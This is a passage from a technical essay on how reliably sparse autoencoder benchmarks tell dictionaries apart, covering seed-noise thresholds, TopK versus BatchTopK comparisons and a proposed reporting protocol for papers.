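If reconstruction isn't enough, researchers need other measures that can tell similar dictionaries apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests the measures in Karvonen and colleagues' suite. In one test, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the measurement. If those five scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ before the gap is reliable at the 95 percent level.

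| Measure | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Concept accuracy from five latents, 113 datasets | 0.008 |
| Concept accuracy from five latents, 5 datasets | 0.012 |
| Automated explanations of latents | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents deleted | 0.031 |
| Concept accuracy from one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents deleted | 0.083 |

Averaging several scores for each dictionary lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$ with three scores and $1.5s$ with five. The paper's text gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't match the formula.

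Chanin also trained four nested BatchTopK dictionaries that differed in one training setting, using three seeds for each. FVE and squared error ranked the four in the same order for every seed. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the dictionaries that clearly stood out from noise: four basic measures, including FVE, squared error and the share of latents in use; two versions of the concept test with 113 datasets; and one measure of whether editing an attribute leaves others intact. On nine measures, a different dictionary scored best with each seed, although this would happen 38 percent of the time by chance.

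BatchTopK's gain in FVE is therefore small but probably measurable. If other models vary between seeds about as much as Baker and Li measured, five seeds per rule should usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.002. A correspondingly small improvement in the latents could easily go unnoticed on the other benchmarks.

Passing a noise threshold doesn't make a measure valid either. TopK's lead over BatchTopK on targeted probe perturbation at a target of 320 is larger than the threshold in the table. But on artificial data with known features, Chanin found that scores at that test's usual setting had essentially no correlation with how well a dictionary had recovered the features. With 50 or more latents deleted, the scores fell as training progressed. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Because of these failures, the audit advises using neither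 test, and Baker and Li cite that advice. The audit didn't cover feature absorption, so the absorption scores of TopK and BatchTopK have no comparable threshold.

Implementation details can also matter more than the seed. Baker and Li changed six of them one at a time, including the form of the bias, the initial scale of the decoder and the distribution of its initial weights. Every change shifted at least one measure by more than seven times the variation between seeds. They tested these changes in variational dictionaries or dictionaries with an extra penalty on activations. The one detail they also tested in plain TopK made no difference. Even so, a comparison between rules should use the same code for everything except the rule.

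### A reporting protocol

A paper that compares fixed and variable counts could keep mean L0 as its main budget and add the following.

1. A histogram of the per-token count, with the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum. Readers who care about long explanations can then judge the cost for themselves.
2. The evaluation text, the sequence length and the exact rule for excluding tokens, with the count and error on BOS and other high-norm tokens reported separately.
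3. Error by count. The researcher groups tokens by how many latents the variable-count dictionary uses and gives both dictionaries' errors on each group, raw and divided by squared length. High-count tokens may simply be harder, so the useful comparison is between dictionaries on the same tokens.
4. A test-time control. The researcher runs the variable-count dictionary with exactly $k$ latents on every token, and the fixed-count dictionary with a threshold that gives the same mean. This separates the effect of varying the count from what each dictionary learned in training.
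5. At least five training seeds per rule, with the measured mean L0 of every run on the evaluation text instead of its target.
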